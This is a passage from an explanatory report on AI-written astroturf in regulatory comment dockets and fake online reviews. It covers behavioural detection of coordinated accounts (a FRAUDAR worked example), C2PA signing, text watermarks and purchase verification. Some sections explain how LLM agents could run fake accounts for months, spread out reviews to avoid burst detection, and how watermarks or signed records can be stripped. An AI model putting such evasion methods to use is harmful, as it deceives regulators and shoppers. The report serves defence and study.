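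CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers asked California's attorney general in March 2026 to find out who was behind the comments. "Astroturf" means fake grassroots support. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote, around the same time. Investigators with legal powers could demand CiviClick's records, which should show whether each person named agreed to a letter and what software wrote it.

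### Other denials and suspicious templates

Air regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area also received emails opposing their rules in 2025, from a campaign run by Speak4, another company that advertises AI features. Takemura reports that ten people named as senders told the San Francisco Chronicle they hadn't sent the emails. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline, and learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about the messages. Again, the denials suggest that the emails were sent under people's names without their knowledge, but don't show whether AI wrote the text.

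One of two federal dockets that drew similar suspicion in the summer of 2026 was for a proposal by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives to have gun buyers state their biological sex on purchase forms, even if it conflicts with their identity documents. The Advocate's *Trump’s proposed anti-trans gun rule suddenly had thousands of new supporters* (2026), first published by Assigned Media, reports that the share of comments in favor rose from 5.1% to 54% in 72 hours. To cause such a swing, a campaign would need to add slightly more comments than the docket already held, which is easy when a docket has a few thousand.

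Assigned Media found that 2,072 comments fitted a single template with interchangeable words. A template with ten positions and four choices for each can produce 4¹⁰, or just over a million, differently worded comments. But the order of the ideas stays the same, so an analyst who finds the pattern can identify all of them. The template and the timing suggest a single organizer, but they don't prove fraud, because an organizer could have given real supporters a word-swapping tool.

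The other docket concerned 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many American employers offer. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation of nearly 12,000 comments in favor of the proposed rule. The comments followed five templates, and some carried the names of dead people. Bloomberg tried to contact dozens of the people named, and in five cases the person or a relative denied submitting a comment. Bloomberg also asked more than two dozen firms and groups that backed the rule who had run the campaign, and none said they knew.

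Both campaigns were easy to spot because their comments were repetitive. If an organizer had used an LLM to write each comment separately, with different arguments and details, reporters might never have noticed. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent crude campaigns, so nobody can use them to estimate how common AI-written fakes are.

### A total that anyone could inflate

Until September 2026, anyone could raise the number of comments shown on Regulations.gov without submitting that many comments. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, explain that a person who attached a file could say it contained comments from several people and enter any number up to 999,999, which the site then added to the public total. When they tested this on one docket, its total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

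| Docket | Shown as received | Posted | Explanation for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised rules for federal grants | 496,606 | 164,654 | Probably inflated |
| Bureau of Land Management docket | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | The researchers' own test |
| Maintenance order for one Airbus model | 656,575 | 4 | Probably inflated |
| Federal protection of waterways | 121,798 | 2,095 | Mostly one posted letter for each mass campaign |

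Reporters had cited the figure of about 500,000 comments on the grant rules as a measure of public interest. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on September 4 but left the old totals in place.

The waterways docket also shows why a gap isn't proof of manipulation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) posts one representative letter for thousands of identical ones, and it posted 47 such letters in that docket.

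Even a correct total counts form letters together with comments people wrote themselves. Tech Policy Press' *The Public Rejects OMB’s Federal Financial Assistance Rule* analyzes about the first 51,000 comments posted on the grant rules, of which 94% were opposed. About 16% were form letters. Only about one in eight opposing comments came from a form-letter campaign, compared with nearly nine in ten supporting comments. Leaving out form letters would therefore have made the docket look even more one-sided, although the people who signed them may have been sincere.

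### How much docket text AI writes

The only direct measurement found little AI writing, but it covered proceedings where nobody had much reason to fake public support. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* used Pangram to check for AI writing in all the comments in two FCC proceedings, one about replacing old telephone networks (61 comments) and one about rules for satellites (83). Pangram classed 131 of the 144 comments as fully human-written, two as fully AI-written, and 11 as having some AI involvement.

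Most of the comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organizations. Lawyers and specialists write such filings to persuade by argument, so they gain little from submitting many versions. The institute warns that AI-written comments are more likely in dockets that attract mass campaigns. Nobody has published a comparable scan of the South Coast emails.

Scanning for AI text also can't show whether a comment was filed under the name of someone who didn't write it. The 401(k) docket contained comments in dead people's names, and a person may have written the templates for them.

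### Letters to state legislators

In a 2020 field experiment described in *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 advocacy emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators. The emails covered six issues, including gun control and health care. Kreps and Kriner chose at random whether each email would be one written by a person or one written by GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. Legislators have no duty to answer letters, so a reply is some evidence that an office took one seriously.

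Legislators' offices answered 17.3% of the letters written by humans and 15.4% of those written by GPT-3, an AI model. On three of the six issues, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. If staff had recognized the AI letters and thrown them away, the gap would have been much larger. Today's models write far better than GPT-3, so the gap might now disappear.

But the experiment didn't measure whether the letters changed legislators' votes, or whether legislators even saw them. Some offices may answer any polite message. The experiment also tested single letters, whereas a campaign sends thousands so that officials will notice the volume. The North Carolina commissioners discovered the false attribution because their replies reached the people whose names were on the emails. An organizer who invents both the names and the email addresses can receive the replies and avoid being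 discovered this way.

### What agencies do, and what Congress might require

Federal agencies already have ways to handle mass comments, such as software that groups identical or similar letters. In 2021, Steven Balla and six colleagues reviewed these practices for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Their report, *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments*, treats mass campaigns by real people as legitimate participation and distinguishes them from comments written by software and comments filed under false names, because each raises different legal and practical problems.

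The Conference then recommended that agencies let people whose names had been misused ask to have the comment removed or their names taken off it. This protects victims who find out, but it doesn't help with invented names or with people who never search a docket for their own name. The Conference is now revisiting the subject, and Marcum and Paine note that in October 2026 it asked the public how agencies should process comments.

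LLMs make comments harder to group by wording, but agencies can also use LLMs to group them by argument. Suppose 20,000 comments average 300 tokens each. At OpenAI's list price for GPT-6.2 Astra, reading them all would cost:

20,000 × 300 × $8 ÷ 1,000,000 = $48

Staff would still need to check the groups, since the software might group one important objection with thousands of routine ones. But a large number of comments need not overwhelm an agency that only has to find and answer the arguments. Sorting comments doesn't help, though, when a board wants to know how many residents really object.

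H.R. 9643, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), would write some of these practices into law. Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana sponsored the bill, and it was before a House committee in July 2026. It would require agencies to:

- verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being submitted each electronic comment
- label comments that belong to a mass campaign
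- adopt a policy on computer-generated and mass comments within a year, and post it online within 60 days of adopting it.

The bill would let agencies post one sample from each campaign if they stated how many similar comments they had received. It would also give Congress's audit office two years to report on how common computer-generated comments are and how they affect rulemaking. The bill states that it shouldn't discourage mass comments or affect how agencies consider them.

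The check for a human submitter would, if it worked, stop a program like Weiss's. It would not stop an employee from submitting letters in other people's names, because the employee is human. Preventing that would take a check of identity or consent, which the bill doesn't require. Labels for mass comments might also miss AI-written campaigns, because the bill defines mass comments as "identical, or substantively identical", and an LLM can give each supporter a different argument.

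The South Coast agency is considering a secure comment portal and human verification for every submission. Planning experts interviewed by Planning Magazine suggest lighter measures, such as asking for a ZIP code or a few words about the commenter's connection to the issue. These are easy for honest residents, but a manipulator can take ZIP codes from a mailing list and use an LLM to make up the connection.

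### AI help and impersonation

California State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 in February 2026. Planning Magazine reports that the bill would let public agencies ignore AI-generated feedback and clarify that AI systems are not "members of the public" under state laws on open meetings and public records. Cabaldon argues that public engagement has depended on "some friction, some effort", which AI can eliminate.

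This could create a problem for people who use AI to express their own views, such as a tenant who speaks little English and has ChatGPT draft a complaint. H.R. 9643's definition is also hard to apply. It calls a comment computer-generated if software produced most of its "substance", but agency staff can't tell from the finished text whether the tenant or the model supplied the argument.

One of the FCC filings suggests that AI writing help has become ordinary. In a comment from Embratel TVSAT, a satellite company, Pangram found almost no sign of AI in the opening sections on the company's background and its views on foreign ownership, but much more in later sections on technical rules and reporting. The Technology Policy Institute infers that lawyers wrote the core of the filing and used AI for the more routine parts. The institute's post about the scan was also written by Claude, as it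 discloses at the top.

The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't forbid AI-written comments, and an agency has to answer one that raises a significant point. But New York's settlements show that state authorities can punish filing a comment in someone's name without their agreement, whether a person or an AI wrote the text. An agency that wants to stop impersonation should therefore check whether the named person approved the comment. It can do this by writing to that person, although few may reply.

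A comment can be false even if the person who signed it consented to its submission. For example, a pharmacist could willingly sign an AI-written letter about drug shortages that never happened. The agency would find that the pharmacist was real and had approved every word, but it would still need to ask for the pharmacy's order records before relying on the letter.

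## Detecting coordinated accounts by their behavior

Reporters could spot the template comments on the gun and 401(k) dockets because the wording repeated. When every comment or review is worded differently, investigators can still check which accounts posted them, when, and from where. This approach, called anomaly detection, works whether a person or an LLM wrote the text. It works best when a manipulator has to reuse accounts, but it is weakest where honest people happen to behave alike.

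### Traces that remain when the text is perfect

A broker who sells 50 reviews needs 50 accounts to post on the customer's page, usually soon after the order. Such a campaign can leave four traces, though each can also have an innocent cause.

| Trace | Why fraud produces it | What else produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Many reviews within a few days | The customer wants results quickly | An advertising campaign or a news story |
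| Several accounts on one device or internet address | One person runs them all | A family, an office or a hotel's wifi |
| The same accounts reviewing the same sellers | Accounts cost money, so brokers reuse them | Neighbors who use the same local shops |
| Unusual ratings, such as an unbroken run of five stars | Customers pay for five stars | A new business that is simply good |

Amazon argues that outsiders often misjudge bursts of reviews because they can't see whether a seller has bought advertising. Its software combines advertising data with customers' reports of abuse, review histories and the links between accounts.

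Rating patterns also need careful interpretation, because a good business can earn a run of five-star reviews honestly. *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform*, by Watson, Matherly and Kirmani, examines 4,963 businesses that Yelp had publicly flagged for suspected review manipulation. For 22% of them, the first five reviews all gave five stars. In a comparison set, 43% of all reviews gave five stars. If every business had that same rate, only 1.5% would start with five in a row (0.43⁵). But a business that gets five stars from 90% of its reviewers would have a 59% chance of starting that way (0.9⁵).

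Links between accounts can also reveal how many people are behind a campaign. *Search Rank Fraud De-Anonymization in Online Systems* (2018) uses the fact that Google Play accounts run by one fraudster tend to have reviewed more of the same apps than accounts run by different fraudsters. For each suspicious app, its program links the reviewers who also reviewed other apps in common, then splits this network at its weakest links. It keeps splitting as long as both pieces are more tightly linked than the whole. Each remaining cluster may be the work of one person.

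### Finding a dense group, step by step

Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, search a whole site at once. Their method treats the site as a graph, with accounts on one side, products on the other, and a line for each review. It then looks for a group with unusually many reviews inside it. The simplest score is:

score = reviews inside the group ÷ (accounts + products in the group)

Suppose a site has ten accounts and eight products, A to H. A broker runs accounts 1 to 4, and the sellers of products A to D have paid for reviews.

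| Account | Products reviewed |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, G |
| 4 | A, B, C, D, H |
| 5 | E, F |
| 6 | F, G |
| 7 | G, H |
| 8 | H, E |
| 9 | E |
| 10 | F, A |

The search starts with all accounts and products, removes whichever one has the fewest remaining reviews, and recalculates the score. It repeats this until nothing is left, then returns the set with the highest score. The table combines some steps, and the order of tied items is arbitrary.

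| Removed | Reviews left | Accounts and products left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 | 18 | 1.72 |
| Account 9 | 30 | 17 | 1.76 |
| Accounts 10, 5 and 6 | 24 | 14 | 1.71 |
| Product F | 23 | 13 | 1.77 |
| Account 7 and product G | 20 | 11 | 1.82 |
| Account 8 and products E and H | 16 | 8 | 2.00 |
| Account 1 | 12 | 7 | 1.71 |

The score never gets back to 2.00, so the search returns accounts 1 to 4 and products A to D. It leaves out account 10, an honest customer who bought product A.

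The broker's reviews of E to H are camouflage, meant to make the accounts look normal. They don't help here, because they fall outside the group and leave its score at 2.00. They would help against a detector that measured the share of an account's reviews that went to suspicious products, because each extra review lowers that share.

More camouflage can still cause trouble for uninvolved sellers. If all four accounts reviewed all eight products, the highest-scoring group would contain 32 reviews and score 2.67 (32 ÷ 12). The search would still find the broker's accounts, but it would also return four products whose sellers had not paid for reviews.

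Hooi and colleagues reduce this problem by giving less weight to reviews of popular products, which attract many honest reviewers. If a product has d reviews, each counts as 1 ÷ log(d + 5), or 0.43 for a product with five reviews and 0.14 for one with a thousand. The weight depends only on the product's total number of reviews, so camouflage still can't lower the score of the broker's group.

### How much fraud can stay hidden

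The search doesn't try every possible group, but Hooi and colleagues prove that it always finds one with at least half the best possible score. When the search first removes a member of the best group, everything else still present has at least as many connections as that member. Adding up those connections and halving the total, because each review is counted at both ends, shows that the set at that point scores at least half as much as the best group.

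This gives a limit on hidden fraud. If the search returns a group with score g, a broker with m accounts and n paying products can have posted at most this many fake reviews for them:

2 × (m + n) × g × log(m ÷ λ + 5)

λ is the smallest share of a paying product's reviews that are fake. Hooi and colleagues assume it is at least half, since a seller gains little from a few fakes among many honest reviews. The table uses a λ of 0.5, 100 paying products, and an invented g of 0.3.

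| Broker's accounts | Most fake reviews that can escape | Per product |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 420 | 4 |
| 500 | about 2,500 | 25 |
| 5,000 | about 28,000 | 280 |

A broker can therefore hide more fake reviews by using more accounts, but not by improving the writing. The method forces manipulators to spend more on accounts, which makes text that costs nothing to produce less useful to them.

The guarantee covers the score, not particular accounts, so the search could return a dense group of honest accounts, such as fans of one author, and miss a slightly less dense group of fraudulent ones. How much fraud can go undetected depends mainly on how dense a site's honest groups are. In the data Hooi and colleagues used, fraud was easiest to detect on TripAdvisor and hardest on Amazon.

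*On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs* (2018) found in its tests that the method also has trouble with lopsided groups. If a seller buys 200 reviews for a single product from accounts that do no other work, the group's unweighted score is only 200 ÷ 201, or just under 1. The Amazon sellers in He and colleagues' study recruited real people with their own accounts, and a recruit who takes only one such job leaves almost no links to find.

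### Measured accuracy and doubtful labels

To test FRAUDAR, Hooi and colleagues planted 200 fake accounts, and 200 products for them to promote, in a sample of Amazon reviews. They measured its accuracy with the F-measure, which is high only if a method finds most of the fakes and flags few honest accounts. The F-measure was above 0.95 (the maximum is 1) when each fake account reviewed at least 4% of the planted products, or eight on average. This held with and without camouflage. But the planted fraud followed a pattern the researchers chose, so a real broker's accounts may be harder to find.

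They also ran the method on 1.47 billion follower links from Twitter in 2009. It found a group of 4,031 followers and 4,313 followed accounts, with 68% of all possible links between them. People who didn't know which accounts the method had flagged then judged a sample of accounts by their profiles and tweets. The judges classed 57% of the flagged followers and 40% of the flagged followed accounts as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of unflagged accounts of similar popularity. These labels are a useful check on the method because the judges didn't use the links it had searched.

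Newer systems often use graph neural networks, which learn to classify an account from its own features and those of the accounts and products connected to it. Amazon uses these networks to find groups of bad actors, and LLMs to analyze anomalies in its data. *Let Relations Speak* (2026) combines both kinds of model in one fraud detector.

Researchers who test such systems on real reviews seldom know which ones are fake. Many treat the reviews that Yelp filters out as fake, as Luca and Zervas did when measuring restaurant review fraud. Amos, Maio and colleagues warn in *Reviews in Motion* (2022) that researchers often rely on a single download of Yelp's pages, although the filter's decisions may change later. The filter can also be biased. MarTech's *Yelp More Likely To Filter Extreme Reviews & New Accounts [Study]* notes that reviews from accounts without an established reputation are more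 likely to be filtered, whether real or fake.

A detector trained on Yelp's filtering decisions learns to copy the filter's mistakes. Suppose 180 of 1,000 reviews are fake, and Yelp filters out 160 reviews, of which 120 are fake and 40 are genuine. A detector that copied the filter exactly would score 100% on a test that used Yelp's labels, but a quarter of its flags would be wrong and it would miss a third of the fakes.

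Simulations avoid this problem because the researchers decide who cheats. *CABAL* (2026) simulates a conference where reviewers bid for the papers they want to review and some secretly bid for one another's. One dense-group search found 16 of 18 colluders in one scenario and 42 of 47 in another. But it flagged 89 of the 140 reviewers in the first scenario and 77 in the second, including 60% and 38% of the honest ones. Another method flagged 14 of the designated colluders when they bid honestly and only 12 when they colluded, so it was probably detecting shared research interests. These error rates may not apply to shopping sites, where reviewers have less in common than specialists in one field.

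Outsiders can apply network methods to public data too. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about one in eight five-star reviews from verified purchases on Amazon belongs to a network that looks like coordinated recruitment. If that is roughly right, recruited reviewers leave enough links for outsiders to detect many of them. The estimate isn't a measured fraud rate, because outsiders can't see payments or devices, and an honest buyer's review can fall inside such a network.

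### Blocking, hiding, pausing and warning

Amazon blocks or removes reviews it is confident are fake and sends doubtful cases to investigators. It can also close accounts, sue, and bar customers from posting reviews. Yelp leaves suspicious reviews out of a business's average rating and moves them to a separate part of the site. A platform can also pause new posts on a page during a sudden burst of reviews. This stops a review bombing before it changes the average, but it also keeps real customers from posting.

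Detection speed matters because fake reviews can benefit a seller before a platform removes them. Gu, Cao and Fang (2026), in *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, found that manipulated reviews in Apple's App Store raised an app's sales rank within a week, even when the reviews were negative. On Amazon, He and colleagues found that deletion took more than 100 days on average, so sellers had probably already received most of the benefit by then.

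Platforms can also warn readers. Since 2012, Yelp has placed alerts on the pages of businesses it suspects of manipulation, usually leaving them up for about 90 days. Yelp uses some alerts to report offers of payment for reviews and others to report suspicious activity, such as many positive reviews from one internet address.

Watson and colleagues compared ratings at alerted businesses with those in a large comparison set. Ratings began to rise almost four years before the alert and peaked at 0.32 stars above the baseline. They returned to the baseline as soon as the alert appeared and did not differ significantly from it for the next three years.

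This doesn't prove that the warning itself stopped the fraud. Yelp also discounted the fake reviews, and it may have watched those pages more closely. The businesses may have stopped buying reviews because they had been caught. Yelp chose which businesses to flag, so there is no randomized control group.

Watson and colleagues showed 303 people a Yelp page for a café. A randomly chosen half saw an alert about paid reviews first, to isolate the effect of a warning.

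| | No alert | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Expected trustworthiness of the reviews (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Interest in visiting or recommending (1 to 7) | 4.84 | 4.26 |
| Yelp's integrity (1 to 7) | 4.48 | 5.17 |
| Read at least one review | 78% | 65% |

The alert made people more wary of the café and raised their opinion of Yelp, but it also led fewer of them to read the reviews. When Yelp posts a real alert, it has already set aside the reviews it considers fake, so readers who skip the rest may miss mostly genuine ones.

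Participants' better opinion of Yelp may not last, since they rated the site's transparency soon after seeing an example of it. Similarly, INFORMS's *New Research Says Displaying Fake Reviews Increases Consumer Trust in Review Platforms* reports that 80% of survey respondents agreed that they trust a platform more if it shows the fraudulent reviews it has found. The full headline presents this as an 80% increase in trust, which the survey didn't measure.

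Watson and colleagues also conclude that alerts lead people to write better reviews of other businesses. Among 26,999 Yelp users who had posted on a page with an active alert, later reviews were about one word longer than expected, on an average of 141 words, which is too small a difference for a reader to notice. "Useful" votes rose more, by about a third, but users weren't randomly assigned to see an alert, so those who did may have differed in ways that affected their later votes.

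A George Mason University study of the same Yelp alerts suggests that businesses caught using fake praise can damage their reputation and lose consumers' trust, which agrees with the café experiment. Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026) quotes Yi Cao, an accounting professor at George Mason. The study appears to be separate from the Watson paper, since none of that paper's three authors works at the university.

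Cao adds that Yelp relies substantially on reports from consumers and business owners. These reports may be a weak source, because shoppers seldom recognize fakes. The University of South Florida (2025) describes five experiments in which people tried to tell real reviews from fake ones, and attributes their mistakes to a "truth bias", the habit of believing statements unless strong evidence contradicts them. Business owners may have better evidence, such as knowing that a reviewer was never a customer, but they also have a motive to report honest criticism as fake.

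Alerts about a particular business seem more useful than general warnings. The general banner that Akesson and colleagues tested undid less than half of the harm from fake reviews. With a Yelp alert, readers can see which business to doubt. Retailers such as Amazon may be less willing to post such alerts because they could lose the sale, whereas Yelp earns most of its money from advertising.

### AI agents that run accounts for months

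An AI agent is an LLM-based program that can carry out a series of actions, such as browsing a site, rating products and posting at intervals. A broker could assign an agent to each account and have it behave like an ordinary customer for months before posting its first paid review. Brokers could always have hired people to do this, but the labor was expensive.

Bursts of fake reviews are harder to detect when a broker spreads the reviews over time. Suppose a product normally gets 20 reviews a week, arriving independently, so that the weekly total has a standard deviation of about 4.5. If a broker adds 100 in one week, the total is 22 standard deviations above normal. Spread over 26 weeks, the same 100 reviews add fewer than four a week, which is within ordinary variation. The half-year total would still be 4.4 standard deviations above normal, but a seller could attribute a slow rise to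 better advertising.

Agents can also produce camouflage, varied ratings and natural posting times for almost nothing. But they still have to review the products that sellers pay to have reviewed, and an agent running 50 accounts leaves the same links between them as a person would. To avoid those links, the broker needs more accounts, devices, internet addresses and, on some sites, purchases. Delay is also a problem for the broker, because sellers want reviews soon and a ban wastes months of preparation.

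The evidence on such agents comes mainly from attacks designed by researchers. *TH-GNN* (2026) studies fake profiles that LLM agents run to influence a site's product recommendations. It reports that a strong text-based detector does no better than chance on data without review text. It also finds that links between accounts and products help detect fake profiles even when their text looks genuine. Documented sellers of fake reviews seem less advanced, since even the Singapore operator relied on people to post his AI-written reviews.

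### When the flagged accounts are genuine

Behavioral methods often flag whole groups, so one mistake can remove many genuine reviews. If the sample was representative, human judges would not have classed about 1,700 of the 4,031 follower accounts in FRAUDAR's Twitter block as fraudulent. A platform that closed the whole block would have closed those accounts too. Some were probably fakes that looked normal, but others may have belonged to real people.

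When a review site removes accounts that look coordinated, small businesses and new customers have the most to lose. A restaurant that asks 20 regulars for reviews may get them from 20 first-time accounts in one week, several of them on its own wifi. Removing those reviews could erase most of the restaurant's page, and readers would lose reports from people who had eaten there. The same removal would hardly matter to a chain with thousands of reviews.

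The certainty a platform needs before removing a review depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If wrongly removing a genuine review does three times as much harm as leaving a fake one up, removal makes sense only when the review is more than 75% likely to be fake. In less certain cases, the platform can temporarily leave the review out of the average rating and ask the reviewer for a receipt.

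## Proving that a review comes from a real transaction or source

A receipt is one kind of provenance, meaning checkable information about where a statement came from. Review sites that also handle sales already have the equivalent in their order records. Two newer kinds of provenance describe a file or a text instead of a sale. One is a signed record of how someone made a file, and the other is a statistical watermark that an AI model leaves in its writing.

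| Provenance | What a successful check shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded purchase or stay | An account paid for this product or room | Whether the buyer used it, wrote the review or got the money back |
| Signed record | The holder of a particular key signed this file, and nobody has altered it since | Whether the content is true |
| Text watermark | A particular provider's model probably wrote the text | Whether the reviewer had the experience |

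### How each check works

A shop links each order number to the buyer's account. When that account submits a review, the site looks for a matching order before accepting the review or marking it verified. Sites that don't handle sales can let businesses send review invitations to their customers. Which? distinguishes these transaction checks from account checks, such as confirming an email address. A broker's old account with a genuine history can pass an account check but still fail a transaction check if it has no matching order.

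The main standard for signed records is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that publishes it. C2PA's *Content Credentials* sets out the technical details. In outline:

1. A camera or program records facts about a file, such as when and where someone created it, what tools they used and whether those included AI.
2. It links these facts to the file's exact content, so that any later change is detectable.
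3. It signs the result with a secret key.
4. The viewer's software checks the signature and whether the content still matches.

The viewer still has to decide whether to trust the signer. C2PA (2025) cautions that a valid record shows only that the information is well-formed and has not been tampered with, not that it is true.

A signed photo of a flooded hotel room could support a guest's complaint, as long as the camera signs only what it photographs. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane by exploiting the camera's multiple-exposure mode. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon said it would revoke every certificate it had issued.

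Signing a short review is harder because plain text has no separate place to store a signature. C2PA encodes the signed record in invisible characters, which survive copying and pasting, according to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. According to a document published by the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for text characters, using invisible characters this way breaks the standard's rules. A forger who wants to hide that an AI wrote the review can also remove the record by retyping the text. Signed records therefore work best for people who want to keep them, such as news photographers.

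A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the word choice. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding token select a random half of the model's vocabulary, called "green" tokens. The provider's software makes green tokens slightly more likely, and anyone with the key can later count them. Text without the watermark should be about 50% green. The table assumes that the watermark raises the green share to 70% and that a site tolerates one false alarm per 10,000 unmarked texts.

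| Length of text | Green tokens expected without a watermark | Green tokens needed for a flag | Watermarked texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | 20 | 32 | 11% |
| 200 tokens | 100 | 127 | 98% |

The Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues sampled averaged about forty tokens, so a watermark of this strength would miss most reviews. It would work much better on referee reports, which are longer. But the site needs every AI provider to watermark its output, and forgers can download a model and run it without the watermarking step. Honest customers who polish their reviews with a mainstream chatbot have no reason to do that, so a site that deleted watermarked reviews would mostly punish honest customers.

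### Hotel reviews on Expedia and Tripadvisor

The best test of a purchase requirement predates LLMs. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared reviews of the same 2,931 American hotels on Expedia and Tripadvisor in October 2011. Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night through the site in the previous six months, while anyone could post on Tripadvisor.

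The hotels averaged 3.52 stars on Tripadvisor and 3.95 on Expedia, but this doesn't prove that Tripadvisor had more fakes, because its users may have been harder to please. Mayzlin and colleagues therefore tested whether the gap between the sites depended on who had a reason to cheat. A hotel with a competitor nearby is a likely target for fake complaints, since a guest who avoids it may book next door. Small owners have more reason to cheat than companies with many hotels, because a fake review helps only one hotel, but getting caught can hurt all of the owner's hotels. For example, when an executive at one Irish hotel solicited positive reviews, Tripadvisor also removed reviews from other hotels in the same group.

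The table shows how each circumstance changed a hotel's share of bad or five-star reviews on Tripadvisor relative to Expedia. Figures are in percentage points, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Circumstance | One- and two-star share | Five-star share |
|---|---|---|
| Another hotel within half a kilometer | +3.0 (0.7 to 5.3) | −1.2 (−3.6 to 1.1) |
| An independent hotel nearby | +1.7 (−0.1 to 3.6) | −0.5 (−2.5 to 1.5) |
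| A hotel nearby whose owner has several hotels | −2.5 (−4.2 to −0.8) | −0.4 (−2.3 to 1.5) |
| The reviewed hotel is independent | +1.4 (−0.8 to 3.5) | +2.4 (0.4 to 4.4) |
| The reviewed hotel's owner has several hotels | −0.1 (−1.3 to 1.1) | −3.1 (−4.7 to −1.5) |

A hotel's neighbors affected its share of bad reviews, and its own ownership affected its share of five-star reviews, as one would expect if hotels were attacking rivals and praising themselves. For a hotel with the average 120 Tripadvisor reviews, the estimates imply:

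- about six more bad reviews if it is near an independent hotel with a small owner than if it has no neighbors (3.0 + 1.7 = 4.7% of 120)
- about seven more five-star reviews if it is independent and has a small owner than if it belongs to a chain and has a large one (2.4 + 3.1 = 5.5% of 120).

The evidence that hotels attack their neighbors is stronger than the evidence that they praise themselves. Guests seldom know who owns the hotel next door, so differences in taste between the two sites' users can't easily explain why a neighbor's owner matters. But Tripadvisor's users might like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do. When Mayzlin and colleagues accounted for the hotels' age, class, location and facilities, the five-star estimates fell by about half. The estimate for independent hotels was no longer statistically significant once they also accounted for differences between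 the big hotel brands.

These are differences between types of hotel, so they don't show how many reviews on either site were fake. Expedia's requirement also limited the number of reviews. Its hotels averaged only 42 each, although other differences between the sites probably contributed to that.

LLMs may have made Expedia's booking requirement more valuable. In the study's model, each additional fake review is harder to produce than the one before, partly because an owner's thirtieth review must not resemble the first 29. An LLM removes that difficulty on sites where anyone can post, but an owner still needs a booking to fake a review on Expedia.

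### Newer comparisons of verified and unverified reviews

*A comparison of hotel ratings between verified and non-verified online review platforms* (Figini, Vici and Viglia, 2020) compares ratings of 182 hotels in Rimini, an Italian seaside resort, on Tripadvisor and on Booking.com, which requires reviewers to have made a booking. Tripadvisor ratings varied more at 80% of the hotels. They were also higher on average at 64% of the hotels, the reverse of the American pattern. Fake reviews could explain both differences, but the sites also used different rating scales and may attract different guests. The study assumes that a verified site can't contain fake reviews, which is wrong if owners can book their own rooms or recruit someone to do it.

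A comparison within one site avoids some of these problems. In *Optional purchase verification in e‐commerce platforms*, Kokkodis, Lappas and Kane (2022) analyzed 336,043 book reviews to find out what happens when a site labels verified purchases but still accepts other reviews. They conclude that the option reduced fake reviews, most of which were positive, and that ratings fell as a result. Reviews also became longer and more helpful. So a site may get some of the benefit of verification without excluding anyone. The Trustpilot study by Lerman and colleagues suggests that open reviews change more when new AI models are released, though it can't establish who wrote them.

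An unverified review can mislead even when no business arranged it. Anderson and Simester (2014), in *Reviews Without a Purchase*, found that about 5% of the reviews on a large retailer's website came from customers with no record of buying the product, and that these reviews were significantly more negative than the rest. More than 12,000 of the retailer's best customers had written such reviews. Anderson and Simester point out that these customers had made more than 150 purchases on average, so they were unlikely to be working for a competitor. Some may have received the product as a gift, but others were probably reviewing something they had never used.

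### What a verified fake costs

A seller can pass a purchase check by recruiting a buyer and refunding the price, as in the Facebook groups that He and colleagues studied. The table applies the researchers' method to a $20 product and a $300 hotel night. The product figures use their rates for sales tax, PayPal's fee and Amazon's commission, and an invented production cost of $12. The hotel's 13% tax, 15% booking commission and $30 cleaning cost are also invented.

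| | $20 product | $300 hotel night |
|---|---|---|
| Refund to the recruited buyer, including tax | $21.31 | $339.00 |
| Fee for sending the refund | $0.58 | $8.70 |
| Making the product or cleaning the room | $12.00 | $30.00 |
| Money the seller gets back through the site | −$18.40 | −$255.00 |
| **Total for praising one's own product or hotel** | **$15.49** | **$122.70** |
| **Total for attacking a rival's (refund and fee only)** | **$21.89** | **$347.70** |

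The figure for a hotel praising itself applies only if the room would otherwise have been empty. On a busy night, the hotel would also lose the $225 it could have earned from a real guest, for a total of $347.70. Before ChatGPT, brokers sold posted reviews for about $5 each. A purchase check therefore makes a fake hotel review at least 24 times as expensive, but a fake review of the $20 product only about three times as expensive.

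These costs apply only if the site doesn't accept a review until the buyer can no longer cancel. Otherwise an attacker could book a room, post a review and then cancel for a refund. A hotel can also avoid most of the expense by offering $20 to a guest who was staying anyway. Which? considers verification largely ineffective against such rewarded reviews, so a site has to look for other evidence to catch them. For example, *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024) uses links between buyers to find Amazon products with purchased reviews.

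### Customers and employees without a receipt

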